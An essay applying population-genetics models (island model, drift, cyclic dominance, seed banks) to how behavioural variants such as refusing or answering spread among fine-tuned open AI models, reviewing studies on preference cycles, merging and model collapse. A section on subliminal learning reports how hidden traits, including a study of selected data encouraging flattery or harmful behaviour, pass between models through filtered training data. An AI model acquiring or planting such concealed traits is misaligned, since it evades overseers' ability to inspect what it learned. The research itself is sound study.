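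Weak preferences have a different effect when there are many communities and a steady supply of mutations. *Effect of population structure and stabilizing selection on quantitative genetic variation* (Li, Hermisson and Sachdeva, 2026) studies the island model with the same form of selection and checks the results with simulations of 100 groups. The two versions were equally common overall until the number of migrants passed a critical level, above which one version became common in most groups. Diversity within groups was highest near that level, as in the table above.

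In their model, stronger selection lowered the critical level of migration, whereas b/12 rises with b. When selection is weak, drift keeps changing which version is in the majority in each group, so local majorities have little protection. In that case, mutation keeps the overall shares even, and stronger selection overcomes mutation at a lower level of migration.

### Local or shared popularity

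The b/12 threshold requires users to respond to what is popular in their own community. Colleagues' recommendations fit this assumption, as did the counts in the eight music worlds. Hugging Face instead shows everyone the same download counts. Selection in each community then depends on the overall share:

S(xᵢ) = b·xᵢ(1 − xᵢ)(x̄ − 1/2).

A popularity list shared by all communities can remove diversity that separate local lists would preserve, because it gives a local majority no protection. If answering copies make up 51% of the whole population, users favour them even in a community where nearly everyone runs the refusing variant. Any copying between communities, however slight, then lets the leading variant take over everywhere, at least when drift is negligible.

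### Which kind of selection fits open models

At least among people who browse a hub, a modest advantage for popular models is more plausible than an advantage for rare ones. Music Lab participants responded to visible download counts, hubs display such counts, and downloads on hubs are only loosely related to quality. But official branding and missing documentation could produce the same pattern of downloads, and none of these studies measures how a model's growth depends on its share. Among OpenRouter's users, novelty, quality and price have evidently outweighed any advantage of popularity. There is better evidence that people choose models to suit particular tasks, though it is also observational.

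The evidence is weaker still for behavioural variants, because all these studies compare individual models. Five competing models may all refuse the same requests, in which case a change in their shares would not make refusing them any more or less common. With Newberry and Plotkin's method, researchers could determine whether rarity helps or hurts a variant, and by how much. They would need records of which behaviours each community adopted over time, and release dates to separate the effect of rarity from that of novelty.

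## What if there are many variants that affect one another's success?

With three or more variants, copying between communities can maintain or destroy diversity, depending mainly on whether the variants could last together in one large, well-mixed community. If they could, copying restores variants that small communities lose by chance. Otherwise, the variants all stay in use only if the communities are separate enough, and heavy copying ends that separation.

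### From two variants to three

One number is enough to describe a community with two variants. If 20% of copies answer a class of requests, the other 80% refuse. With three variants, one number is not enough, because the other 80% can be split between the remaining two variants in different ways.

Suppose variant 1 beats variant 2, variant 2 beats variant 3, and variant 3 beats variant 1, as in rock-paper-scissors. Biologists call this cyclic dominance. Each new user compares two randomly chosen copies and picks the stronger with probability (1 + s)/2. Variant 1's share then changes each generation by

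s·x₁(x₂ − x₃).

When variant 1 makes up 20% of all copies, its share grows if most of the other copies are variant 2 and shrinks if most are variant 3. A formula S(x) that depends only on a variant's own share can't describe this, so the results for two variants may not apply to three or more.

If replacement is gradual and drift is negligible, the three shares circle around one third each without settling. A small circuit takes about 11/s generations, or 110 when s is 0.1. This cycling doesn't protect the variants from drift. Selection leaves the product x₁x₂x₃ unchanged, while drift reduces its average by a fraction 3/K per generation. In a community of 100 copies, the chance that all three variants remain therefore eventually falls by about 3% a generation, the same as if users had no preference. Once one variant is lost, the stronger of the other two usually takes over.

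The outcome changes if the effect of a win, g, differs from the effect of a loss, h. Variant 1 then grows at a rate of g·x₂ − h·x₃ relative to the community's average, and the other two follow the same pattern. If g is greater than h, the shares spiral in to equal thirds and stay there. If h is greater, they spiral outward, and the community swings from nearly all one variant to nearly all the next until drift removes one. With g = 0.15 and h = 0.05, small deviations from equal thirds halve every 42 generations, and with the values swapped, they double in the same time.

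### Three strains of bacteria

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues used three strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to test the effect of mixing. One strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. The sensitive strain outgrows a resistant one, because the mutation that blocks the toxin also hinders nutrient uptake. The resistant strain outgrows the toxin-maker, because carrying the toxin genes slows the toxin-maker's growth.

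The researchers grew the strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. Some bacteria grew on undisturbed plates. Each day, the researchers pressed the old plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which transferred the bacteria and preserved their spatial pattern. All three strains stayed abundant on these plates, and photographs showed patches of one strain advancing into patches of another. In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and the toxin-maker both fell below detectable numbers, and only the resistant strain remained.

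Flasks differ from plates in more than mixing, so the team also pressed some plates onto the velvet several times at different angles. These scrambled plates gave much the same result as the flasks, which is good evidence that mixing was the cause. It is less clear how long the strains could have coexisted on undisturbed plates, because the team stopped after a week when some of the sensitive bacteria had evolved resistance.

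### A critical level of mobility

*Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) examines how much movement such a cycle can withstand. The paper simulates three species on a square grid where each site holds one individual or none. An individual can kill a neighbour of the species it beats, leaving an empty site that a neighbour of any species can then fill by reproducing. Because a kill reduces the loser's numbers at once but the winner's don't grow until it reproduces, the species' shares swing more and more widely in a well-mixed population.

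Individuals also swap places with neighbours or move into empty sites. Mobility is the area one individual typically explores per unit of time, as a fraction of the grid. The researchers used grids from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites and recorded how often two of the species had died out after as many time units as there were sites.

With killing and reproduction both at rate 1, all three species coexisted below a mobility of (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. Above that threshold one species took over, and each had the same chance of being the survivor. The change was sharper on larger grids. On the largest grid, an individual at the threshold explores about 18 sites per unit of time.

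At low mobility, the species form rotating spiral waves in which each species advances into the area held by the one it beats. The distance between waves grows with the square root of mobility, and at the threshold the waves no longer fit on the grid. For a 10 cm laboratory dish, Reichenbach and colleagues put the threshold at about 500 square micrometres per second. The mobility of *E. coli* can exceed 1,000 in very soft agar, so an experiment could test mobilities above and below the threshold.

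Waves like these cannot form in the island model, where all communities are equally close to one another, but separation can still help preserve diversity. Reichenbach and colleagues note that in 1974 S. A. Levin found a critical mobility in a model of two linked patches.

With many communities and very little copying, each community runs a single variant most of the time, and communities switch variants in a rock-paper-scissors pattern. For example, a copy of variant 3 can arrive in a community full of variant 1 and take over. If p is the chance that such an arrival succeeds, the chance that all three variants remain in the whole population eventually falls by 3Mp/C per generation.

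With 50 communities of 100 copies and s = 0.1, p is about 18%. With one migrant per community every hundred generations, the chance falls by 0.011% per generation. If the same 5,000 copies are completely mixed, it falls by 0.06%, more than five times as fast. The difference is even larger when losses outweigh gains, because the mixed population then spirals outward even without drift.

### Many types with varied interactions

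Real collections of fine-tuned models contain far more than three types, and some may help each other. Garcia Lorenzana, Altieri and Biroli (2023), in *Interactions and migration rescuing ecological diversity*, studied a model in which many species compete or cooperate to different degrees. In their main calculation, every community exchanges migrants with every other, as in Wright's model. But communities have no fixed number of places, so a community can empty out. The abundance Nᵢ of species i in one community follows

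dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(1 − Nᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ) + D(N̄ᵢ − Nᵢ) + noise of variance 2T·Nᵢ,

where N̄ᵢ is its average abundance over all communities.

The number αᵢⱼ measures how much species j holds back species i, and a negative value means that j helps i. The researchers drew these numbers at random, with competition stronger than cooperation on average. In the main case, the two species in each pair affect each other equally. The researchers varied the migration rate D and the strength of drift T, which is higher when local populations are smaller.

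In an isolated community, drift eventually removes every species. With enough migration, a species that disappears from one community returns from others where it is still common. Some species die out everywhere, mainly those that are harmed most by their competitors, but the rest persist.

When drift is strong, average abundance falls smoothly as migration decreases, and reaches zero at the same migration rate as for a species with no rivals. Interactions hardly matter near that point because every species is rare. The surviving species decline together rather than disappearing one by one, so a count of species would give little warning of the collapse.

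When drift is weak, the species can persist together at migration rates too low for any of them alone, because the species that suffer most from competition have died out and those left help one another on balance. But this mutual support also means that all the species suddenly die out together when migration falls below a critical rate. Raising migration to just above that rate does not bring back a population that has shrunk to very low numbers, because recovery begins only at the higher rate that a lone species would need.

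The team checked this in simulations with 200 species and 400 communities. At T = 0.18, over a range of migration rates, populations that started large survived and those that started small died out. At T = 0.8, starting size made no difference. Survival below the lone-species threshold also depended on varied interactions, since all species died out there when every interaction was the same.

Collapse in this model means that no variants are left, whereas fixation leaves one variant in every place. The nearest parallel to collapse would be communities that stop running open models altogether. Open models could support one another if, for example, a good coding model made a planning model more useful, but any value of αᵢⱼ for them would be a guess.

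### Why migration helps in one model and harms in the other

In both models, a species' success depends on its rivals. The difference lies in what would happen in one large, well-mixed community without drift.

In Reichenbach and colleagues' model, coexistence is unstable in such a community. The species last only because different parts of the grid are at different stages of the cycle, and movement evens out those differences. Garcia Lorenzana and colleagues instead chose interactions that give a large community a single stable mixture. Diversity is then lost mainly through drift, which migration counteracts. With unlimited migration, their equations become those of one large community without drift. They left out interactions that vary more strongly, which can produce several stable mixtures or chaotic fluctuations.

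Under cyclic dominance, heavy copying can therefore either help or hinder diversity. In the example with g greater than h, a large mixed community settles with each variant at one third. Heavy copying therefore helps small communities keep all three variants, much as it helps them keep two variants when users favour the rarer one.

Even when mixed coexistence is unstable, some migration can help preserve diversity by returning variants to communities that have lost them, provided the communities do not all fluctuate together. *Dispersal-induced survival of predators in metacommunities due to transient chaos* (2026) models linked patches with identical conditions. Predators survive over a wide range of migration rates because their numbers fluctuate chaotically and out of step between patches. In *Spatiotemporal noise stabilizes unbounded diversity in strongly-competitive communities* (2026),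 the fluctuations come from growth rates that change randomly and differently for each species and patch. A popular release that reached every community of AI users at once could remove this benefit by making the communities change together.

### Do preferences between language models form cycles?

Cycles can arise when people judge models by several criteria. Suppose model X is the most accurate, followed by Y and then Z. Y is the fastest, followed by Z and then X, and Z gives the shortest answers, followed by X and then Y. If a user comparing two models prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three criteria, they will prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

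*Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for such cycles in test results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its metrics included accuracy, running time and length of output. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three metrics put at least one set of three models in a cycle. This criterion is easy to meet, because the search covered every combination and weighted each metric equally. Someone who cared mostly about accuracy might see no cycle.

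*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why a single language model makes inconsistent choices. The model may combine several preference orderings, each of which is consistent. However, the paper is about models' own preferences rather than people's preferences among models.

Evaluators often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older OpenAI models as judges in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments of three models' answers were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments were inconsistent on 21% to 23%, largely because the order of the answers affected its choices. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions and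 both answer orders, they found no cycle among 20 models.

Human votes also depart from a simple ranking, but only slightly. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, gives each model one score. The scores imply that if X beats Y at odds of 2 to 1 and Y beats Z at 2 to 1, X should beat Z at 4 to 1. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, tested this rule on 15,001 votes between 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. This excess is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.008), but it does not require a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. If X beat Z at 3 to 1, the rule would fail even though X was still the best of the three. Xing also notes that pooling different voters and prompts can produce the same pattern.

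Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found in 1.8 million Arena votes that when people compare two versions of the same model, the better one wins more often than the scores predict. A version predicted to win 70% of the time wins about 76% of the time. People may be judging near-copies on the few details that differ. The effect raises the better version's win rate but doesn't change which version wins more often, so it creates no cycles. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than a single score per model.

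Direct competition between models can produce upsets. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips overall but won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished two places higher. However, GPT-5.2 beat all nine opponents. If adoption followed these results, GPT-5.2 would take over even if some of the others beat one another in a cycle. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first in chess and in Werewolf, a game of deception. Different tasks therefore favoured different models, which is closer to communities having different preferences than to cyclic dominance.

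Overall, the evidence for cycles in people's preferences between models is weak. But these studies compare individual models and pool many users, so they could miss a cycle between behavioural variants in one community.

Somewhat better evidence suggests that similar models take users from each other. Bakshi and colleagues asked four language models to choose among three answers. Replacing an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one option raised the odds of choosing the remaining option over the copied one by about 10%. The effect was smaller and less certain when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, and in human ratings it was clear for only one pair of models.

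If users choose in the same way, another refusing model would draw users mainly from similar refusing models and fewer from an answering one. An unusual variant would then keep some of its users no matter how many near-copies of its rivals appeared. Some methods for breeding populations of models create this effect on purpose by rewarding models that fill an empty niche.

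## How do copying, fine-tuning and merging models differ from biological migration?

Copying can be far more unequal than biological migration. One popular model can reach every community at once, which speeds up drift and can undo the protection that copying gives to rare variants. Fine-tuning helps diversity by creating variants, and stored files help by allowing lost ones to be restored. New base models may matter more than any of these, because they can replace the whole population before drift or selection has had much effect.

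| Island model | Fine-tuned models | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Flows into and out of each community balance | One community can supply all the others | Faster drift, weaker selection |
| Migrants are a random sample | Users import what they like | Selection grows with the rate of copying |
| Communities receive different migrants | Many communities import the same model at once | Much faster drift |
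| A lost variant is gone | Someone can restore it from a file | Variants last longer |
| All copies have the same chance of being copied | A few models have most of the descendants | Faster drift, with large jumps |
| Variants pass on unchanged | Fine-tuning changes them, often in the same direction | New diversity, but communities become alike without copying |
| Each copy has one parent | Merging combines several | Averaging tends to weaken rare traits |
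| Traits spread only with their carriers | Traits can also pass through training data | Communities are more alike than copying alone would make them |
| The population continues indefinitely | New base models replace it | Long-run results may never apply |

### What a copy displaces

An animal that migrates leaves its old group, while a copied model keeps running where it was. This difference alone doesn't change the island model's equations, which only track the variants that fill each community's K places.

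The prediction depends on what limits the number of places. If each user runs one model, the limit is the number of users. If computing power is the limit, a small model takes up less of it than a large one, and new hardware adds places without removing any variant. Attention may be the tightest limit. If 5,000 people choose from a shared list of twenty models, drift acts on those twenty models, a much smaller population than the 5,000 running copies.

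Because copying a model leaves the original in place, migration between communities can also be much more unbalanced. Suppose there are 50 communities of 100 copies each, and one of them is a hub. Every generation, each of the other 49 takes 5% of its copies from the hub, and the hub takes 1% of its copies from them. The hub then supplies 245 copies a generation. A group of 100 animals could not send out that many migrants.

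To find the effect on drift, we trace ancestors as in the neutral case. Going back one generation, a copy's ancestry has a 5% chance of entering the hub if it is outside and a 1% chance of leaving if it is inside, so it is in the hub five sixths of the time. The ancestors of two copies are both there (5/6)², or 69%, of the time, and when they are, they have a 1 in 100 chance per generation of sharing a parent. Ne is therefore about 100/0.69, or 144, although 5,000 copies are running. Two equally common variants would coexist for roughly 200 generations before one was lost, instead of about 7,000.

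### Migrants that users choose

In the island model, migrants are a random sample of the whole population, so migration never makes a variant more common overall. Users, however, usually have a reason for importing a particular model. Suppose they are twice as likely to import any given answering copy as any given refusing one. While answering copies are rare, this bias raises their share by a factor of about 1 + m each generation. With m = 0.05, it helps the answering variant as much as a preference of s = 0.05 would. More copying then strengthens selection, and the variant that importers prefer spreads everywhere. If importers instead look for behaviour that their own community lacks, copying favours rare variants.

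Many communities may also import the same model in the same week, for example after a popular release. Suppose that in every generation, one model picked at random from all those running replaces a share m of the copies in every community. Two randomly chosen copies both come from that model with probability m², in which case they share a parent. The effective population size, Ne, therefore cannot be much more than 1/m², however many copies there are. This limit is about 100 at m = 0.1, and doubling m cuts it to a quarter.

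Copying the same model into every community can reverse the benefit of copying when users favour rare variants. In the earlier example with 30 communities of 100 copies, s = 0.01 and x* = 0.5, ten migrants per generation kept both variants in use for 173,000 generations. If the ten arrivals are copies of the same model in every community, both variants stay in use for less than 200 generations on average. Random changes in different communities no longer cancel out, because the arrivals shift all the communities in the same direction at once.

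### Stored files as a seed bank

Seeds can lie in the soil for years before they germinate, and biologists call this store a seed bank. As *A new coalescent for seed-bank models* (2014) points out, a type can disappear from the active population and return later when dormant forms revive. A model variant with no running copies can likewise return if its files are still stored.

Seed banks also slow drift. Suppose a line of descent spends G generations in storage for every generation in use. The ancestors of two copies can share a parent only when both are in use, which happens 1/(1 + G)² of the time. According to *Effects of population- and seed bank noise on neutral evolution* (2017), the drift term shrinks by this factor, so Ne is multiplied by (1 + G)². If G is 4, a well-mixed population of 5,000 copies drifts like one of 125,000, and two equally common variants last about 173,000 generations.

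Storage slows selection by a factor of 1 + G, which is less than it slows drift, because a variant benefits from its advantage only while it is in use. With G = 4, a preferred variant takes five times as long to spread, but drift is less likely to stop it. *Fisher-Wright model with deterministic seed bank and selection* (2016) notes that seed banks also reduce the differences between linked populations. Fewer migrants should therefore be enough to keep both variants in use when users favour whichever is rarer.

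These results apply when storage is short compared with the time drift takes. For longer storage, *Population genetic models of dormancy* (2020) describes models that treat the active and dormant populations as two islands with migration between them. A model hub corresponds to the dormant island, but it can hold one file of a variant whether one copy is running or a million, whereas common plants leave more seeds than rare ones. If people sometimes pick old files at random, rare variants gain more from storage than they would in a seed bank.

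In the extreme case, the archive never changes and holds both variants in equal numbers. If one adoption per generation comes from this archive, a well-mixed population of any size keeps two thirds of the maximum diversity in the long run, by the same reasoning as for one migrant per generation. Real archives are less dependable, because owners delete files and new software may not run old ones. Random changes in the size of a seed bank reduce the diversity it preserves, and waves of deletions would probably do the same on a hub.

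### When a few parents have most of the descendants

The island model gives every copy the same chance of being copied. If some models have many more descendants than others, two copies are more likely to share a parent. *On the eigenvalue effective size of structured populations* works this out from the average of Y(Y − 1), where Y is the number of offspring, because Y(Y − 1) counts the ordered pairs of copies that share a given parent. In a population of constant size N, the average number of offspring is 1, so the average of Y(Y − 1) equals the variance V. The chance that two copies share a parent is then V/(N − 1), and

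Ne ≈ N/V.

With purely random copying, V is about 1 and Ne is about N. Now suppose that in each generation, 20 of 5,000 copies produce 250 offspring each and the other 4,980 produce none. V is then about 249, so Ne is about 20. If neither variant is preferred and both start with equal shares, fixation takes an average of 1.39 × 20, or about 28 generations. With weekly replacement, that is just over half a year, compared with more than 130 years if all 5,000 copies had an equal chance of being copied.

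Selection is also less reliable in such a population. If two variants start with equal shares and user preference gives one an advantage of s = 0.05, that variant displaces the other in 73% of cases, whereas with Ne = 5,000 it would almost always do so. With s = 0.01, it does so in only 55% of cases. Restoring old files also does less to maintain diversity, because most restored copies never become parents. Keeping half of the maximum diversity takes about 125 restored copies per generation, compared with one every two generations in a well-mixed population of the same size where every model is equally likely to become a parent.

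The formula assumes that success is luck and does not pass from parent to offspring. If models succeed because of a trait that their descendants inherit, selection will spread the trait faster than drift alone would.

The formula also assumes that no single parent produces much of the next generation. Eldon and Wakeley (2006), in *Coalescent processes when the distribution of offspring number among individuals is highly skewed*, studied populations where one individual occasionally has a very large number of offspring. They found five possible mathematical limits for a large population. Only one is the usual model, and the others make very different predictions about diversity. Their data from Pacific oysters suggest that, in rare events, one individual's offspring replace about 8% of the population. A popular release could easily do the same among AI models. A variant's share would then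 change in jumps, and the diffusion equations in earlier sections, which describe many small changes, would no longer apply.

In *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions*, Okada and Hallatschek (2021) examined populations where the chance of having more than u offspring falls as u^(−α). When α is above 2, the usual model holds and drift takes on the order of N generations. This falls to N^(α − 1) when α is between 1 and 2, and to ln N when α is 1. For a million copies, drift takes about a million generations in the usual case, 1,000 at α = 1.5 and 14 at α = 1. These figures leave out constant factors, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

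A preferred variant is also less likely to take over, because whether it is among the few with a huge number of offspring depends more on luck than on its advantage. Its chance of taking over is normally proportional to its advantage, s, but for α between 1 and 2 it is proportional to s^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 1.5 this is s², so halving the advantage cuts the chance to a quarter.

In these populations, common variants tend to gain share even when nobody prefers them. Okada and Hallatschek simulated 10,000 histories of a variant that started at 1%, with no selection. The average share stayed at 1%, but the median fell towards zero. A common variant has more copies, so it is more likely to include the generation's biggest success. Rare variants make up for this on average through occasional large jumps. Someone who followed a few AI models for a few years would probably miss those jumps and mistake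 the common variants' gains for user preference.

Big successes that happen separately in each community also keep communities different. Eldon and Wakeley (2009), in *Coalescence times and FST under a skewed offspring distribution among individuals*, found that groups in the island model can differ noticeably even when the number of migrants is very large, because one parent's offspring can fill a large part of a community before migration mixes them with others. The formula FST = 1/(1 + 2M) then gives too low a value. A success that reaches every community at once makes them more alike.

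### Fine-tuning as directed mutation

Biologists usually treat mutations as rare and random with respect to what the organism needs. Fine-tuning changes models much faster than mutation changes organisms, and people do it with a purpose. Even its side effects can tend in one direction, as when ordinary training data weakened refusal in experiments by Cao and colleagues.

Laufer and colleagues found signs in the descriptions and licences of models on Hugging Face that developers tend to make the same changes when they fine-tune a model. If changes were random, two models fine-tuned from the same parent would differ from each other more than either differs from the parent, because each has its own changes. Instead, the siblings were on average more like each other than like the parent.

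Directed change adds a term to the equation that does not depend on copying. Suppose that in each generation, people turn 2% of refusing copies into answering ones and 0.5% of answering copies into refusing ones. If neither variant is preferred, the expected share of answering copies moves toward 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005), or 80%, and covers most of the distance in about 40 generations.

Every community moves towards the same 80%, whether or not it copies from others. For communities of 100 copies, the backward calculation gives an FST of 1/(1 + 2 × 100 × 0.025), or 0.17. Without fine-tuning, communities would need 2.5 migrants per generation to become this similar. If researchers estimated copying rates between AI communities from how similarly their models behave, they could infer substantial copying where there was none.

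### Merging as recombination

Developers can merge several trained models into one, usually by averaging their weights. If four models come from the same base and only one has learned to answer certain requests, the merged model gets a quarter of the weight change behind that behaviour. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares this to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin objected to Darwin that blending would halve the effect of a rare useful variant at every cross until it disappeared. Genes avoid this problem because each is inherited whole or not at all, as variants are in the island model.

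Behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. Suppose a merge of three models answers only if at least two of its parents do. The merged model then follows the majority, like a user who asks three others which variant they run and adopts the most common one. If such merges make up 12% of new copies and the rest copy one model at random, common variants gain the same advantage as in the earlier lock-in example with b = 0.24, even though no user prefers popular models. If one answering parent is enough, merging favours the answering variant. Which rule fits better probably varies from trait to trait.

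Gilestro proves that training a new model on the average of its parents' outputs gives a very rare trait the same chance of survival as training it on a single parent chosen at random. With N parents, the mixture is N times as likely to include the trait, but the trait is then N times rarer within it, so the two effects cancel. For more common traits, averaging outputs is safer because the result depends less on which parent has the trait.

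Other ways of combining models keep each parent's contribution intact, for example by passing each request to the specialist trained for it. This is closer to genetic recombination, which can combine useful traits from different lineages in one descendant. Without recombination, all of a model's traits spread together. If a model that refuses becomes popular because it writes good code, refusing spreads too, even among users who don't care about it. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Recombination could also give the coding skill to models that answer, so the success of one trait would reduce diversity in the others less.

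Refusing and answering are harder to combine, because one model cannot do both for the same request. Gilestro's merging experiments, covered in the next section, suggest that such conflicts damage a merge more than large differences between the parents' weights do.

Architecture also limits merging. To average two models, a developer has to match each weight in one with a weight in the other, which is impossible if their layers differ in number or size. A community can still install a model with a different architecture, but it cannot use averaging to add that model's traits to the model it already uses. Merging can therefore make models within a family more alike without removing the differences between families.

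### Text as a route between models

Traits can also pass between models through text, without anyone copying or merging weights. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Søren Riis studies a body of public text in which newly generated text replaces a share of the existing text each round. If the new batch has B words, a word with frequency p is missing from it with probability (1 − p)^B. A word that makes up 1 in 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 10,000.

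The word's expected frequency doesn't change, but its variance grows by α²p(1 − p)/B per round, as it would by drift in a population of B/α² copies. Old text slows drift much as stored models do. If new text replaces only a tenth of the old (α = 0.1), drift is a hundred times weaker than if it replaces everything.

Riis also argues that if people publish whatever the models generate, longer patterns disappear until the last few words predict the next one as well as a longer passage would. Some longer patterns persist if people select for quality, correctness or novelty. Models later trained on this text inherit its statistics, including the effects of selection. The proofs cover simple models that predict each word from a fixed number of earlier ones, and Riis does not claim that modern language models follow the same rules exactly.

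Selective publication may favour some behavioural variants. An answer is more likely than a refusal to end up on a website, so public text could contain fewer refusals than expected from the number of models that refuse. Later models trained on that text might then refuse less often.

The way people generate training data can also shift a trait steadily in one direction. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly fine-tuned an image model on its own pictures. When they made the pictures follow the prompts only loosely, the pictures became blurry in later rounds, and when they made them follow the prompts very closely, some features became exaggerated. They attribute this pattern to selection because drift would have no preferred direction.

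### Subliminal learning

Filtering the training text does not always stop a trait from passing from one model to another. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They used a model that preferred owls to generate sequences of numbers, then removed anything that wasn't a number. Another copy of the same base model, fine-tuned on these sequences, also came to prefer owls. Most of their attempts to pass a trait between different base models failed.

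Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. When a student with the same base learns to reproduce those numbers, its activity shifts in nearly the same direction, which in that base also corresponds to liking owls. A different base represents owls differently, so the numbers carry little useful information for a student built on it. In the experiments, undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of its new preference for owls.

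Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared base matters. They trained small models on numbers from teacher models biased towards a certain animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased teachers.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median gain among those students |
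|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Models can pass on traits without sharing a base, but transfer through numbers is then much weaker. Transfer is easier when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate these probabilities.

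Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The smallest model in that test passed its preference to every larger model in its family up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them. As with copies from a hub, traits may flow very unevenly between two groups of models.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one case, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training but in 13% with an empty prompt, close to the untrained model's 9%. Tang and colleagues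 did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA is not always needed.

Subliminal traits fade as they pass down a chain of models. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a fresh copy of the same base model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls, then trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations. The teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers.

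Copying a model file preserves a trait, but passing the trait on through number data weakens it at each step. Training on several sources might dilute the trait further or reinforce it; Vo and colleagues leave this open. The trait can also change as it is passed on, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that student models often acquire related preferences too.

Some hidden effects transfer more easily between models with different bases. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), a model selects training examples from existing data instead of generating numbers. It chose 25,000 pairs of better and worse answers, out of 740,000, that would encourage flattery or harmful behaviour. Effects of this kind also appear in students with a different base.

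In the island model, training data would act as a second form of migration, because a community could acquire a variant through the data without importing any model that carries it. This effect would be strongest between communities that use the same base model. Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences for animals, so it is unclear how often traits such as refusing requests spread this way.

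### New base models

The formulas for fixation and coexistence assume that a population lasts long enough to settle. Populations of open models may not, because developers keep releasing new base models and users move to them. If a new base replaces the old one every year and communities replace their copies weekly, drift has only 52 generations to act. The share of the initial diversity that remains then depends heavily on the effective population size, Ne.

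| Population | Ne | Diversity left after 52 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 communities of 100 copies, M = 1 | 7,500 | 99% |
| The same communities supplied by a hub | 144 | 70% |
| One isolated community of 100 copies | 100 | 59% |
| 5,000 copies with 20 parents per generation | 20 | 7% |

In the standard island model, drift has little effect before the next base model arrives, so it hardly matters whether migration would eventually preserve or destroy diversity. Strong selection has a larger effect. A variant that starts at 1% reaches about 11% in a year with a selection coefficient (s) of 0.05, but only 1.7% with s = 0.01. Only highly concentrated copying or strong preferences would let one variant replace another within a year.

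Switching to a new base model can remove more diversity than a year of drift. If every community adopts a new base that refuses certain requests, the variant that answers them disappears from use at once, however common it was. Diversity then depends on how fast people fine-tune the new base. If 1% of adoptions are new variants, two randomly chosen copies have about a 65% chance of differing after a year, ignoring drift. If 0.01% are, the chance is about 1%.

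Real changes of base are less abrupt. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. This pattern is consistent with one base succeeding another, but the data are counts of files and don't show whether users left one family for the next. Users who keep an old version also give its variants more time.

Developers can also carry a variant over to a new base model by fine-tuning that model on the data they used for the old one. This reuses the data but not the weights, and the same data can produce a different variant on a different base.

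## What have experiments with populations of models shown?

Experiments show that a small number of migrants can restore variety that drift has removed, though most of them studied training data passed down a line of models. Exchanging material between several models sometimes helped them and sometimes ruined them. No experiment appears to have varied both the rate of copying and the kind of selection among fine-tuned models, so the island model's main prediction remains untested in AI.

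### Fresh data as migrants

In model collapse, a model trained on the output of an earlier model tends to lose rare content first, and the loss grows over generations. Gilestro describes this with the mathematics of drift, treating training examples as the population. Each new model learns from n examples generated by its parent and M real examples from a fixed source. Each example is an instance of an item, such as a fact or a skill. Items correspond to variants, and the real examples act as migrants.

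In the long run, the line of models keeps a fixed share of the real data's diversity:

M(2n + M − 1) / (n + 2nM + M²).

If M is much smaller than n, this is close to 2M/(2M + 1), the same fraction as in the neutral island model. As with the one-migrant rule, diversity depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the training set, so ten per generation keep 95% of the diversity whether the set has 200 examples or two million. Gilestro's simulations, with 1,000 items and 200 examples per generation, matched the formula to within 0.5%.

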